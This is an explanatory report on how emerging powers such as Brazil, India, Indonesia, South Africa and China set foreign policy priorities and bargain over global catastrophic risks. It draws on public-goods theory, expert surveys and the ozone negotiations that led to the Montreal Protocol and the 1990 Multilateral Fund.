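# Emerging powers' foreign policy priorities and how they handle global catastrophic risk

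## Emerging powers and global catastrophic risk: the basic ideas

Emerging powers are states whose economic and political weight is growing and which want more say in international rules. Most lists include Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, and some include China. A global catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that would severely harm people across the world, such as a nuclear war or a very deadly pandemic. Emerging powers matter to these risks because the older industrial powers cannot deal with most of them alone. They need other governments to cut emissions, report outbreaks, forgo weapons or accept limits on a technology, and no world authority can order those governments to do so. Whether an emerging power agrees depends on what it stands to lose from the danger, what it would have to give up under the agreement, and what others offer in return.

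### Which states count as emerging powers

There is no official list of emerging powers, and unofficial lists vary with their compilers' purposes. In *Emerging Powers and the Future of American Statecraft*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research institute, Chivvis and Geaghan-Breiner (2024) chose ten states, mainly by the present and future size of their economies and populations. They also weighed diplomatic ambition, strategic importance and geographic spread. They left out the Philippines, which might have qualified on size alone, to keep the list geographically spread. Together the ten states have about a third of the world's people and produce about a fifth of its output.

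In *Global Swing States and the New Great Power Competition*, from the Center for a New American Security, Fontaine and McKinley (2025) name six "global swing states". Each maintains ties with the United States, Russia and China, seeks changes in international rules and plays a dominant role in its region. The centre's first list, in 2012, had four states; Saudi Arabia and South Africa were added as their economic and diplomatic weight grew. *Fulcrums of Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), covers the same six plus Mexico and the United Arab Emirates, on the grounds that all eight are regional heavyweights with thriving economies and a full range of diplomatic, military and intelligence capabilities.

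The BRICS are a different sort of list because the members chose one another. Jim O'Neill, an economist at the bank Goldman Sachs, grouped Brazil, Russia, India and China in 2001 as economies of growing importance, and the four governments later turned the grouping into a diplomatic club. According to BRICS Brasil's *Frequently Asked Questions about the BRICS*, published under Brazil's presidency of the group, South Africa joined in 2011, the leaders decided in 2023 to admit five more states, and Indonesia joined in January 2025, bringing the membership to eleven. Saudi Arabia's membership is uncertain. The Indian government's magazine New India Samachar (2026) counts it as a member, while Franklin Templeton's *Can India make BRICS relevant*, an investment firm's commentary, leaves it off its list of members because it accepted the invitation but is still "considering" accession.

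| State | Chivvis and Geaghan-Breiner | Fontaine and McKinley | CSIS | BRICS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Saudi Arabia | yes | yes | yes | uncertain |
| Türkiye | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Mexico | yes | no | yes | no |
| United Arab Emirates | no | no | yes | yes |
| Argentina, Nigeria, Thailand | yes | no | no | no |
| China, Russia, Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran | no | no | no | yes |

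China is hard to classify as an emerging power. All three Washington lists leave it out, partly because they concern how the United States should deal with states that stand between it and its rivals. Chivvis and Geaghan-Breiner concede that China would belong among "rising powers" but expect no single state on their list to have an impact comparable to China's. Fontaine and McKinley treat it as one of the great powers that the swing states move between. The Indian magazine, by contrast, describes all eleven BRICS members, including China, as major emerging economies. China also claims a place in the Global South, a political label for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. CSIS regards that claim, and Russia's similar one, as an attempt to widen the split between the richest countries and the rest.

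There is good reason to include China among the emerging powers when studying catastrophic risk, because it negotiated over ozone and climate as a developing country, on terms similar to India's. But unlike Indonesia or South Africa, it also has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, a recognised nuclear arsenal and companies that build some of the most capable AI systems. China is therefore a distinct case within the group, and its conduct is weak evidence of what the others will do.

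### What counts as a global catastrophe

U.S. law has defined global catastrophic risk since December 2022, when the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act took effect. Title 6 of the U.S. Code, *Domestic Security*, defines it as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The statute's examples include nuclear war, severe pandemics, abrupt climate change, giant volcanic eruptions, asteroid or comet impacts, and deliberate or accidental harm from emerging technologies.

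That wording gives no number. The Future of Humanity Institute, a former Oxford research centre, gives a rough one on the website for its 2008 book of essays, *Global Catastrophic Risks*. It counts an event that kills 10 million people or does $10 trillion of damage, even if some region escapes unharmed, but not one that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake. The institute deliberately drew no exact line between the two. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses a much higher threshold, the loss of a quarter of the world's population, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades. With some eight billion people alive, that means about two billion deaths, 200 times the institute's figure of 10 million. Kemp, Xu and colleagues call their thresholds partly arbitrary, but the choice affects which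 events count. An influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people would be a global catastrophe by the institute's standard but would fall far short of the one in *Climate Endgame*.

Existential risks are the most severe global catastrophic risks. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) defines them as risks that threaten humanity's premature extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential, so a disaster whose survivors could never rebuild society would count. The definition in the American statute is narrower and covers only extinction. Some writers treat existential risk as a synonym for global catastrophic risk, as *The existential risk space of climate change* observes, but it is clearer to treat it as a subset.

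Ozone depletion does not fit neatly into this scheme. In a chart of risks by scope and severity, the Global Priorities Project classes it as global but only "damaging", a grade below warming of 6°C. It is still a useful case because states negotiated over a worldwide danger and agreed on a treaty that nearly all of them ratified.

### Three kinds of global public good

Protection from a global catastrophe is a public good, because one country's safety does not reduce another's and nobody can exclude a country from the benefit. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), explains that a state that gets the same protection whether or not it pays has a reason to leave the paying to others, which economists call free riding. A government can counter free riding within its own country through taxes and regulations,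 but international agreements depend on consent, so they have to give each member its own reasons to join and comply.

Holding out looks like free riding from outside, but a state that holds out means to settle and withholds something the others need to get better terms, whereas a free rider hopes the others will go ahead without it. Barrett gives the example of the United States, which withheld payments to the United Nations until the General Assembly lowered its share of the regular budget from 25% to 22%. A state's position can also give it this leverage suddenly. When the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, the treaty could not enter into force without Russia.

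The damage done by a state's refusal to contribute depends on how individual efforts combine. For some goods, only the total matters. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is the standard example, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from. A country that refuses to cut therefore alters the result roughly in proportion to its emissions. But a fast-growing economy matters more than its present emissions suggest. Limits raise costs for industry in the countries that accept them, and production can then move to countries that have not, which Barrett calls trade leakage. An emerging power with cheap labour and room to build factories can therefore undo other states' cuts as well as refuse to make its own.

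Other goods depend on the weakest contributor. A disease is eradicated only when it is gone everywhere, so any one country, however small or poor, can defeat everyone's effort. Any emerging power could therefore prevent eradication, whether it refused to act or was unable to. The campaign against smallpox shows why refusal may still be rare. Eradication saved the world an estimated $1.35 billion a year at 1967 values, including $722 million for India, while international assistance totaled about $100 million. India could have made the campaign fail, but it would have lost more than any other country. Some poor countries could not eliminate the disease without outside money, contributions came in slowly, and the campaign nearly failed.

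A third group of goods needs only the single best effort. Deflecting an asteroid, an example from Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007), takes only one capable actor, so a dozen governments could refuse to help without affecting the outcome. Knowledge works the same way. Americans developed the polio vaccines for their own country, and the whole world uses them. An emerging power's refusal matters only if nobody else is both able and willing to act, which does happen. A review of *Why Cooperate?* notes that leaders who would gain by acting alone may still wait in the hope that another capable state will pay. Rich countries also have little reason of their own to look for vaccines against diseases confined to the tropics, so if India or Brazil decided not to fund the research, it might not be funded at all.

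Addressing a single danger can involve more than one kind of public good. In a pandemic, a vaccine needs to be found only once, but keeping a drug effective requires every country to prevent resistance. According to the Global Priorities Project, addressing the risk of nuclear war calls for cooperation by most or all states. Limits on a dangerous new technology would probably resemble a weakest-link good among the states able to build it, since any one of them could do the harm. A state that can't build it has much less leverage, unless it supplies something the builders need or could host them.

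### When a state joins a costly agreement

These ideas fit into a simple condition. Suppose that a catastrophe has probability *p* and would cost a particular state *L*. If the state stays out of an agreement, it faces an expected loss of *pL* and also suffers a penalty *x*, such as a trade restriction. If it joins, the probability falls by *d*. The state then pays *c* to comply and receives *t* in side payments, meaning money, technology or some other benefit given in return for joining. Joining is at least as good as staying out when

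(*p* − *d*)*L* + *c* − *t* ≤ *pL* + *x*.

The term *pL* cancels. Writing *a* for *dL*, the harm to itself that the state averts by joining, leaves

*a* + *t* + *x* ≥ *c*.

In an invented example, with amounts in billions of dollars, the catastrophe would cost the state 3,000, and its joining lowers the probability by 0.001 (a tenth of a percentage point), so *a* = 0.001 × 3,000 = 3. If the side payment is 3, the penalty avoided is 2 and the cost of compliance is 8, then 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, which is just enough for the state to join. Without the side payment, the total drops to 5 and the state stays out. To bring it back in without a side payment, the other members would have to raise the penalty from 2 to 5 or ease the terms until compliance cost only 5.

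If the same catastrophe would cost the rest of the world 57,000, the state's joining is worth 0.001 × 57,000 = 57 to everyone else. Refusing is sensible for the state but very bad for the world, which is the free-rider problem. The others would gain from any side payment below 57, and the state needs only 3, so any amount in between is open to bargaining. A government that understands this may hold out, turning down 3 and asking for 20.

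The value of *d* depends on the kind of public good. For emissions, *d* grows with the size of the state's own cut. For disease eradication, it is close to zero while other countries still have the disease, but large for the last country to act. For an asteroid, it is zero once someone else is dealing with the threat. Existential risks bring a further problem, because *L* counts only the state's own loss. Extinction would take everything from everyone, including people not yet born, but a government that reasons this way counts only its own country's share of the loss, and future generations cannot vote to correct it.

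Penalties are harder to use against large emerging economies than the example suggests. In a chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett argues that a threat must be severe enough to change a state's mind and also credible, meaning that those making it would be better off carrying it out. Harsh trade measures also hurt the countries that impose them. The Atlantic tuna commission restricted trade with states that ignored its catch limits, but the effect was modest because the commission had only about 35 members and a state with a large home market or other customers could withstand the restrictions. India and Brazil have large home markets. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, eventually combined trade restrictions with payments to developing countries.

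The condition leaves out a lot, including distrust. According to *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks*, realist scholars of international relations hold that states expect one another to cheat and care about relative gains, so a government may reject a treaty that benefits it if a rival would benefit more. Fear of broken promises can be included by discounting the promised benefit. If the invented state thinks the side payment has only an even chance of arriving, it counts 1.5 instead of the promised 3, and its total benefit of 6.5 no longer covers the cost of 8. Concern about a rival's gains would need a separate term.

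The value of status is even harder to estimate. Fontaine and McKinley report that the swing states complain of being under-represented in the main international institutions, and that some see the existing order as little more than a mask for Western domination. A government with that view may refuse a treaty it had no part in writing, even when it would gain overall by joining, or accept poor terms in exchange for a role in making decisions.

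The condition also treats a state as a single decision-maker, although costs and benefits fall on different people within it and governments change. In 1995 the US Congress capped American payments for UN peacekeeping at 25% of the total, although the country's assessed share was just over 30%. Argentina is an example among the emerging powers, though it concerns war rather than global catastrophe. Chivvis and Geaghan-Breiner recount that an earlier government rejected calls to send arms to Ukraine even though the country had two suitable helicopters. After Javier Milei became president in December 2023, Argentina decided to send them, with the United States offering compensation.

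## How emerging powers set foreign policy priorities

Heads of government and foreign ministries dominate foreign policy in the large emerging powers. These governments have much the same aims: economic growth, security in their own region, freedom from great-power control and more say in international institutions. They rank these aims differently, and none of the aims determines whether a government will help reduce a global risk. Scholars explain a rising power's willingness to cooperate by its bargaining leverage, its wish for equal status or its domestic politics.

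The Körber Foundation, a German non-profit, has surveyed foreign policy experts in several of these countries since 2023. For the newest edition, forsa's *Emerging Middle Powers 2026* (2026), the polling company asked 1,061 people the same questions online between January and April 2026: 341 in Brazil, 203 in India, 153 in South Africa, 148 in Indonesia and, for comparison, 216 in Germany. The respondents were officials, diplomats, members of parliament, researchers, journalists and business people. The foundation and its partner institutes invited them individually, and the sample is neither representative nor random, according to the Körber Foundation's *Tested, Trusted, Torn?* (2026). The percentages therefore describe well-informed people whom those institutes could reach, and inviting other people might have produced different figures.

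### Who decides

Respondents chose the three actors with the most influence on their own country's foreign policy. India and Brazil differ most below the top two.

| Actor | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Head of government | 72% | 93% |
| Foreign ministry | 81% | 88% |
| Ruling parties | 40% | 18% |
| Business | 38% | 57% |
| Economy ministry | 19% | 8% |
| Defence ministry | 18% | 3% |
| Parliament | 5% | 9% |

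The list had no separate entry for the armed forces, so the defence ministry's figure is the nearest measure of their influence. Geography probably explains much of the gap. India has a long rivalry with Pakistan and a disputed border with China, which became more dangerous after a confrontation in 2020. Brazil has lived in peace with its ten neighbours for more than 150 years, as Sérgio Rodrigues dos Santos, then head of policy planning at its foreign ministry, wrote in the Körber Foundation's *Listening Beyond the Echo Chamber*, the 2024 edition of the survey report. Brazilian respondents put business well above the economy ministry and named trade more often than any other priority.

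Legislatures rank low in both countries, although their legal powers differ. India's cabinet can normally ratify a treaty without a parliamentary vote and needs Parliament only to change domestic law. Brazil's constitution requires Congress to approve treaties that place serious burdens on the nation. Congress can block such a treaty even though it may have little influence on daily diplomacy, so Brazil's 9% probably understates its power over an agreement on, say, emissions or laboratory inspections.

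A new president can redirect Brazilian policy quickly. After Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva took office in 2023, Brazil rejoined two regional organisations it had left and restored normal relations with Venezuela. In surveys of Brazilian experts, 83% disapproved of the government's foreign policy in 2022, under Jair Bolsonaro, while 88% approved in 2025. South Africa differs in the influence of its ruling parties, which 70% of respondents there named among the three most influential actors, nearly as many as named the head of government.

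### What they want

The survey also covered each country's top three foreign policy priorities. The table gives the share of respondents who named each one.

| Priority | Brazil | India | Indonesia | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International trade | 43% | 30% | 18% | 27% |
| Economy, investment and growth | 17% | 22% | 51% | 32% |
| Security and peace | 15% | 12% | 20% | 27% |
| Defence and military strength | 2% | 16% | 14% | 1% |
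| Strategic autonomy and sovereignty | 19% | 9% | 16% | 7% |
| International order and multilateralism | 31% | 2% | 18% | 29% |
| Climate and environment | 20% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

Trade or growth comes first in all four countries. Governments have recently had reason to worry about economic security too, meaning protection against suddenly losing a market or a vital import. In 2025 the United States imposed 50% tariffs that affected about a third of Brazilian shipments. Tatiana Prazeres writes in an essay for the Körber Foundation that Brazil sought talks with Washington while pursuing trade agreements elsewhere, and that its exports still reached a record that year. In India, 81% of respondents wanted more bilateral trade deals and only 14% preferred to rely on the World Trade Organization. About half of respondents in India and Brazil wanted their country to make its critical inputs at home.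 It is therefore hard to win support in either capital for an agreement that slows industrial growth or leaves the country dependent on one foreign supplier.

Regional security matters far more to some emerging powers than to others. In the Körber Foundation's 2024 survey, 49% of Indian respondents named relations with China among their country's most challenging foreign policy issues, compared with 6% in Brazil and 2% in South Africa. Indian experts also regarded the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of foreign infrastructure projects, as a threat to India's sovereignty. A government with a powerful rival next door has to consider how an agreement would affect the balance of power between them, which Brazil rarely has to do.

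Strategic autonomy is a policy of avoiding binding alignment with any great power so that a state can make its own decisions. It grew out of Cold War non-alignment, but it allows a state to be closer to some powers than to others. India cooperates with the United States, Japan and Australia in a security grouping called the Quad. Yet 87% of Indian respondents in 2026 rated relations with Russia as very important, compared with 82% for relations with the United States. Former Indonesian president Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono describes Indonesia's version as having no structural alliance with any power, which leaves the country free to act.

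Support for the doctrine is wide and, in India, growing. In 2026, forsa found that 84% of respondents in Indonesia, 80% in Brazil, 72% in South Africa and 60% in India wanted their country to stay non-aligned between the United States and China. India's figure was 38% in 2023 and 52% in the Körber Foundation's *Emerging Middle Powers Report 2025* (2025). Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Indian respondents who favoured the American side fell from 59% to 32%. Few moved towards China, which only 5% of Indian respondents chose in 2026.

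The doctrine makes it harder to accept a system of controls that one great power runs for its partners than a treaty that binds every member alike, even when the technical limits are identical. Such a system takes away some of a state's freedom to deal with Washington, Moscow and Beijing, which the treaty leaves intact.

Emerging powers also want more influence in international institutions. Respondents in all four countries most often chose the UN Security Council as the most urgent area for international reform, with 72% choosing it in Indonesia and between 43% and 46% in the others. In the 2025 edition, six in ten respondents thought the main international institutions were unlikely to become significantly fairer within five years. Experts in India were the least likely to rate the UN highly relevant to their country, at 36%, compared with 71% in Brazil and 75% in Indonesia.

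People in emerging powers can want more international influence without wanting their countries to pay much more. forsa asked how emerging powers should contribute to development and global public goods, and allowed more than one answer. Only 14% of South Africans, 16% of Brazilians, 19% of Indonesians and 26% of Indians chose a large increase in emerging powers' financial contributions, compared with 41% of Germans. Sharing skills and technical help was far more popular, with support ranging from 51% in India to 75% in Brazil. Such help could considerably improve disease surveillance, but it would do less for problems that mainly require money or require the state itself to give something up.

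### Bargaining leverage

China's record in international cooperation looks inconsistent. It has helped to create some arrangements, benefited from others without contributing much, and threatened to undermine a few unless it got better terms. The political scientists Kastner, Pearson and Rector argue that China's bargaining position on each issue explains these differences better than a general theory of its character does.

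According to one book, China's approach to an international arrangement depends on the quality of its outside options, meaning how well it could do without the arrangement, and on whether the arrangement could work without China. A rising power with poor outside options invests in the arrangement, because it would suffer from a collapse and cannot credibly threaten to cause one. A rising power with good outside options free rides if the others can manage without it and holds out for concessions if they need it. The established powers' alternatives matter too, because a threat to walk away is weaker if the other side can also walk away. The balance between the two sides' outside options is what counts, according to a summary of the book in the Graduate Institute Library's *E-book of the Week* (2020).

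The theory predicts that a state will behave differently from one issue to the next and will change its conduct when its position changes. *China's Strategic Multilateralism* (Kastner et al., 2020) describes how China moved from accepting the existing rules to holding out in global finance, and from holding out to investing in climate negotiations. Growth could account for the change in finance, since a larger Chinese economy is harder to leave out. The change in climate negotiations implies that failure had become more harmful to China.

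The same reasoning predicts that smaller emerging powers will often free ride, because most arrangements can work without South Africa or Indonesia. Disease eradication is an exception because it requires the cooperation of every country where the disease survives.

The main objection is that a state may not act as a single bargainer. Lian (2022) reviews Lee Jones and Shahar Hameiri's *Fractured China*, which argues that China's top leaders usually give broad, vague instructions that the bodies under them interpret, bend or ignore as they compete for power and money. Jones and Hameiri found this pattern in the South China Sea, in security cooperation along the Mekong and in China's foreign development lending. Two agencies pursuing different policies could therefore look from abroad like a calculated shift from free riding to holding out.

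Lian accepts much of this but thinks it understates the leadership's role. Chinese institutions coordinated well when leaders were paying close attention, as in the containment of COVID-19, and China's broad aims in the South China Sea have lasted for years. The objection is therefore stronger for routine business than for matters that reach the top of the government. Even for those matters, outsiders can rarely measure a government's outside options beforehand, and inferring them from what the government later did would make the theory impossible to refute.

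### The pursuit of equal status

Rohan Mukherjee, a scholar of international relations at the London School of Economics, asks why any rising power would be dissatisfied with the existing international order when rising powers are, by definition, doing well under it. In the LSE Review of Books' *Q&A with Dr Rohan Mukherjee on Ascending Order* (2023), he answers that they want wealth and security but also want the great powers to recognise them as equals.

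International institutions can grant or withhold that recognition. Mukherjee calls an institution open if newcomers can become its leaders, and fair if it treats rising powers and great powers without bias. The International Monetary Fund is relatively open because its rules tie votes to economic weight. The Security Council is closed to new permanent members with a veto. The General Assembly is fairer than the Council because every country has one vote. In a review of Mukherjee's book *Ascending Order*, Oates (2023) sets out what the theory predicts when an institution is open but unfair, or fair but closed.

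| | Fair procedures | Unfair procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Open to new leaders | The rising power cooperates | It tries to change how the institution makes decisions |
| Closed to new leaders | It tries to widen the criteria for leadership | It protests against the institution or undermines it |

Mukherjee tested the theory on three rising powers: the United States and the law of naval warfare in the nineteenth century, Japan and naval arms control between the world wars, and India and nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Japan's conduct changed while it belonged to the same arms control system. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the great powers treated Japan as an equal, and it made large military and economic concessions. The United States then extended its ban on Asian immigration to the Japanese. As Mukherjee recounts in 9DASHLINE's *In Conversation with Dr Rohan Mukherjee*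 (2023), Japan's leaders concluded that a racist order would never give them a place of eminence, and they eventually broke with the naval agreements.

India's case helps test whether status or security threats better explain foreign policy priorities. According to *India and the International Order of the Cold War* (Mukherjee, 2022), India supported non-proliferation despite a serious nuclear threat from China, as long as it was treated as a symbolic equal in the negotiations and the nuclear club remained open. It turned against the Non-Proliferation Treaty when the superpowers drafted a text that froze the number of recognised nuclear states.

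Security competes with status as an explanation for India's choices. India's World reports research that traces India's later decision to build nuclear weapons mainly to Pakistan's nuclear programme, especially after a military crisis in 1986–87. Because that decision came later, the research does not refute Mukherjee's account of the treaty, but it suggests that concern for status can give way once a hostile neighbour arms itself.

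Oates's deeper objection is that the rising powers in Mukherjee's three cases may have wanted justice as much as rank. In each case, the rising power also complained that the institution rested on unjust principles, such as racial discrimination or a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. A state that seeks rank will accept a seat in an unequal institution, but one that seeks justice will want the inequality removed. Mukherjee believes that today's India leans towards rank, because it wants the privileges of the great powers and has less reason than before to speak for other excluded countries.

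It can also be hard to judge how open or fair an institution looks to a particular government. Mukherjee told the LSE Review of Books that maritime law is among the areas China wants to reform. Three months later, he told 9DASHLINE that the law of the sea is among the areas where China tries to undermine the dominant rules. If the theory's own author can reasonably classify a case either way, its predictions for that case are imprecise.

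For global risks, the theory implies a deadlock over who moves first. The great powers expect newcomers to earn their place by supporting the order, but the newcomers see little reason to support an order in which they have no ownership. Mukherjee thinks both positions are rational. He also says India does not yet seem to have the resources or the willingness to take on the burdens of leadership and is often content to criticise. Offering newcomers more seats can only help so much, because membership of a club loses prestige as the club grows.

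### Domestic politics

Leverage and status both concern how a government deals with other governments. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) argued that leaders also negotiate at home, in what he called a two-level game. They look for terms that other governments will accept, but they also need the support of ministries, parties, industries and voters, any of whom may prefer no agreement.

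Putnam's main example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, Japan promised to aim for faster growth and the United States promised to lift controls on domestic oil prices. The governments kept almost all of these promises, although each promise had strong opponents at home. Putnam concluded that foreign pressure succeeded only because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy. Some of Chancellor Helmut Schmidt's officials had privately favoured a stimulus but could not overcome the finance ministry and the central bank until the summit gave them a package they could defend. American negotiators invited foreign governments to press the United States harder on oil imports.

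A country's win-set is the range of agreements that would win approval at home. In an invented example, a treaty could require a country to cut its output of a dangerous material by 0 to 10 units. The foreign ministry would accept a cut of up to 8, the legislature up to 6 and the industry ministry up to 3. If each can block the treaty, the win-set runs from 0 to 3. Other countries insist on at least 4, so no agreement is possible. Compensating the affected factories might raise the industry ministry's limit to 5, which would allow a cut of 4 or 5. Paying the same sum into the general budget might not raise that limit. A narrow win-set can also help a negotiator, who can tell other governments that the legislature would reject larger concessions.

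Before the Falklands War of 1982, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements over the islands, but domestic opposition prevented their ratification. In *Two-Level Games in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Heldt and Mello extend ratification beyond formal votes to informal tests such as a leader's approval ratings, so the concept can also apply where the legislature has little power over treaties.

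The theory predicts that an emerging power will join a costly agreement when an influential group at home already wants the policy and the agreement strengthens that group. Applying it requires identifying the particular ministries and industries involved, which is not always easy. Nemiña and Zelicovich, in *Analysis of International Negotiations*, credit Putnam with making the links between domestic and international politics explicit, but warn that the theory can be too simple for a specific negotiation and that some of its assumptions are unrealistic. Milne (2011), in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, used archival records of the Vietnam War talks to challenge the theory.

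Jones and Hameiri question one of the doubtful assumptions, that a domestic dispute always ends in a single policy. They argue that in China the dispute may continue after the decision, with different agencies carrying out different policies. Lian replies that researchers can study the decision and its execution separately, and that Putnam's approach does not rule out disobedience after the decision. Jones and Hameiri's point still matters for any agreement that limits dangerous activities, because a government can sign in good faith and then fail to make its own laboratories or companies comply.

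The three theories can be hard to tell apart because they often predict that a country will refuse the same offer. Suppose rich countries offer India money to accept international inspection of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, but keep all the senior posts in the inspectorate for themselves, and India refuses. If leverage explains the refusal, India should accept a larger payment. If status explains it, India should reject even a generous payment but accept once it gets some of the senior posts. If the obstacle is domestic, both offers may fail until the money or posts go to the ministry or industry that is blocking the deal. Real cases are harder to distinguish, because senior posts bring material influence as well as prestige, and a government that wants money may prefer to demand equality in public.

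### Expert opinion and government conduct

Experts' stated priorities have changed considerably in a short time. For the Körber Foundation's 2024 edition, the polling company Verian surveyed 922 experts online in October and November 2023: 280 in Brazil, 191 in India, 205 in South Africa and 246 in Germany. Climate and the environment was the most frequently named challenge in Brazil, at 38%. It still came first there in the 2025 edition, but in 2026 only 20% named it, behind trade and the international order.

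Part of the fall may come from the wording, because the 2024 edition asked about the "most challenging" issues and the 2026 edition asked about "priorities". The Körber Foundation also suggests that experts no longer single out climate policy because it has become such a settled part of Brazilian diplomacy. If so, the fall does not necessarily mean that Brazil is putting less effort into climate policy.

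Indian views of China have softened a little. The share of Indian respondents who regarded China's global influence as negative fell from 73% in the 2024 edition to 64% in 2026. With about 200 respondents each time, chance alone could produce a difference nearly that large even if the samples had been random. Respondents remain wary of China's influence in India itself, which 76% regarded as negative in 2026.

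The categories forsa used to sort the 2026 priorities don't mention pandemics, nuclear weapons or AI. Some respondents may have had these in mind when they answered "security" or "technological development". But the result suggests that, apart from Brazil's concern with climate, few experts see reducing global catastrophic risk as a leading foreign policy aim in its own right. A government could still act on such a risk if doing so served trade, security or status.

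These answers don't reliably show how governments act, because few respondents make foreign policy decisions. In India, 8% worked in government and 33% in the private sector, while in South Africa 57% came from universities and research institutes. Governments also pursue policies that most experts dislike. In Indonesia, 71% of respondents disapproved of their government's foreign policy in 2025, and Brazil's 2022 government had even less expert support.

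Respondents can also support an aim in a survey without committing to anything. Between 86% and 97% of respondents in the four emerging powers wanted such states to push for reform of global governance, but at most about a quarter wanted them to contribute much more money. An expert who supports an aim in general may oppose what it requires, and respondents did not have to accept or refuse a specific treaty, payment or inspection.

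Leaders' public statements can also mislead. Before the Bonn summit, Helmut Schmidt posed as a reluctant participant, although he privately favoured the stimulus that other countries were demanding. Anyone relying on his speeches would have expected him to refuse.

Ordinary citizens are less involved in these decisions than experts, and their views matter mainly when a leader expects them to affect an election or an approval rating. Even then, they may change the timing of a policy more than its direction. President Jimmy Carter promised at the Bonn summit to free oil prices, but his political advisers later feared how voters would react to higher prices. Carter kept the promise but phased it in, so that American prices would reach world levels only in October 1981, almost a year after the presidential election.

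## Ozone and climate: what China, India and Brazil asked for in return for limits

In negotiations over both ozone depletion and climate change, China, India and Brazil argued that the countries that caused most of the damage should pay to stop it. They eventually accepted binding deadlines for phasing out the most harmful ozone-depleting chemicals, but they set their own climate targets and face no penalty for missing them. Money explains part of the difference, but trade rules, the small number of factories involved and the arrival of substitutes matter at least as much.

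### Why China and India stayed out in 1987

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise harm people, animals and plants. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and stable gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy the ozone layer. A framework treaty in 1985 set no limits, but the Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999 and to freeze their use of halons, a related group of fire-extinguishing gases.

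Developing countries received differentiated obligations, meaning treaty duties that are lighter or start later. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kg of the controlled chemicals per person each year could delay its cuts for ten years and increase its use up to that limit in the meantime. For China, with 1.1 billion people, the limit came to about 330,000 tonnes a year, more than a third of annual world production in the early 1970s.

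China and India still refused to join. Both were investing in industries that the treaty would eventually close, and by 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India four (Pfluger 2010, *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*). A Chinese official acknowledged that China would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, but said the demand for modernisation was so strong that production would continue. For China, the harm avoided by joining did not outweigh the cost, so other countries had to offer a payment or threaten a penalty.

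The 1987 Montreal Protocol recognised that developing countries needed money and technology but did not settle how they would get either. It penalised countries that stayed out by allowing members to trade in the controlled chemicals only with one another. DeSombre (2000) explains in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that this rule gave countries that imported CFCs a good reason to join, but China and India could make their own. They might have supplied other non-members and created a rival market outside the treaty. By 1989, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users in the developing world that had joined.

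China and India used only a small fraction of the world's CFCs at the time, but one estimate put their share at a third by 2008. Their growth alone could therefore undo other countries' cuts, which gave them considerable leverage.

India's objections went beyond cost. Industrial countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88% of the CFCs, and Indian officials thought those countries should solve the problem they had created. They also feared dependence on the foreign companies that owned the substitutes. Some substitutes were only temporary, so India could have had to pay for new technology twice. Indian critics called this "green imperialism". Limits would also have been hard to carry out because two-thirds of the country's CFC users were small or informal businesses, and the government did not know how to find them all.

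### The London bargain of 1990

China proposed an international fund in 1989. It wanted industrial countries to finance the fund entirely and to supply the more expensive substitutes free of charge. At UN Environment Programme (UNEP) negotiations in Geneva in May 1990, China and the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, called for grants on top of existing aid, from a fund that the treaty's members would control, according to UNEP's *Report Of The Second Session Of The Third Meeting* (1990). One delegation wanted the World Bank to pay out of its existing resources instead, but every other delegation that spoke on the issue supported new money. DeSombre writes that the United States had at first opposed a fund because it feared setting a precedent for other environmental treaties.

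The members met in London that June and accepted most of these demands in the London Amendment and in UNEP's *Decision II/8*, which created the Multilateral Fund.

| Demand | What the London meeting agreed |
|---|---|
| Payment for the cost of switching | The Fund meets "all agreed incremental costs" through grants or cheap loans |
| New money | Contributions come on top of other aid |
| A say in spending | Developing and industrial countries have seven committee seats each, and a vote needs a majority of both groups |
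| Access to technology | Members take every practicable step to transfer the best substitutes on fair terms |
| More time | Developing countries keep their ten-year delay |

An incremental cost is the extra expense of doing without ozone-depleting chemicals. UNEP's *Appendices to Decision II/8* lists converting factories, buying patents, retraining workers and closing plants early among these costs. Savings from the change reduce the amount a country can claim, and the Fund favours the cheapest effective option.

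The Fund started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993. UNEP's *Terms of reference for the Interim Multilateral Fund* allowed up to $80 million more as further countries joined. The extra money was plainly meant for China and India, though the terms named no country. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. The head of UNEP told the meeting that two of the countries still outside had over a third of the world's population. The United States agreed to pay a quarter of the initial sum, about $13.3 million a year. Brazil paid nothing and took a seat on the Fund's first executive committee. South Africa owed about $282,000 a year because the scale of contributions classed it as a developed country.

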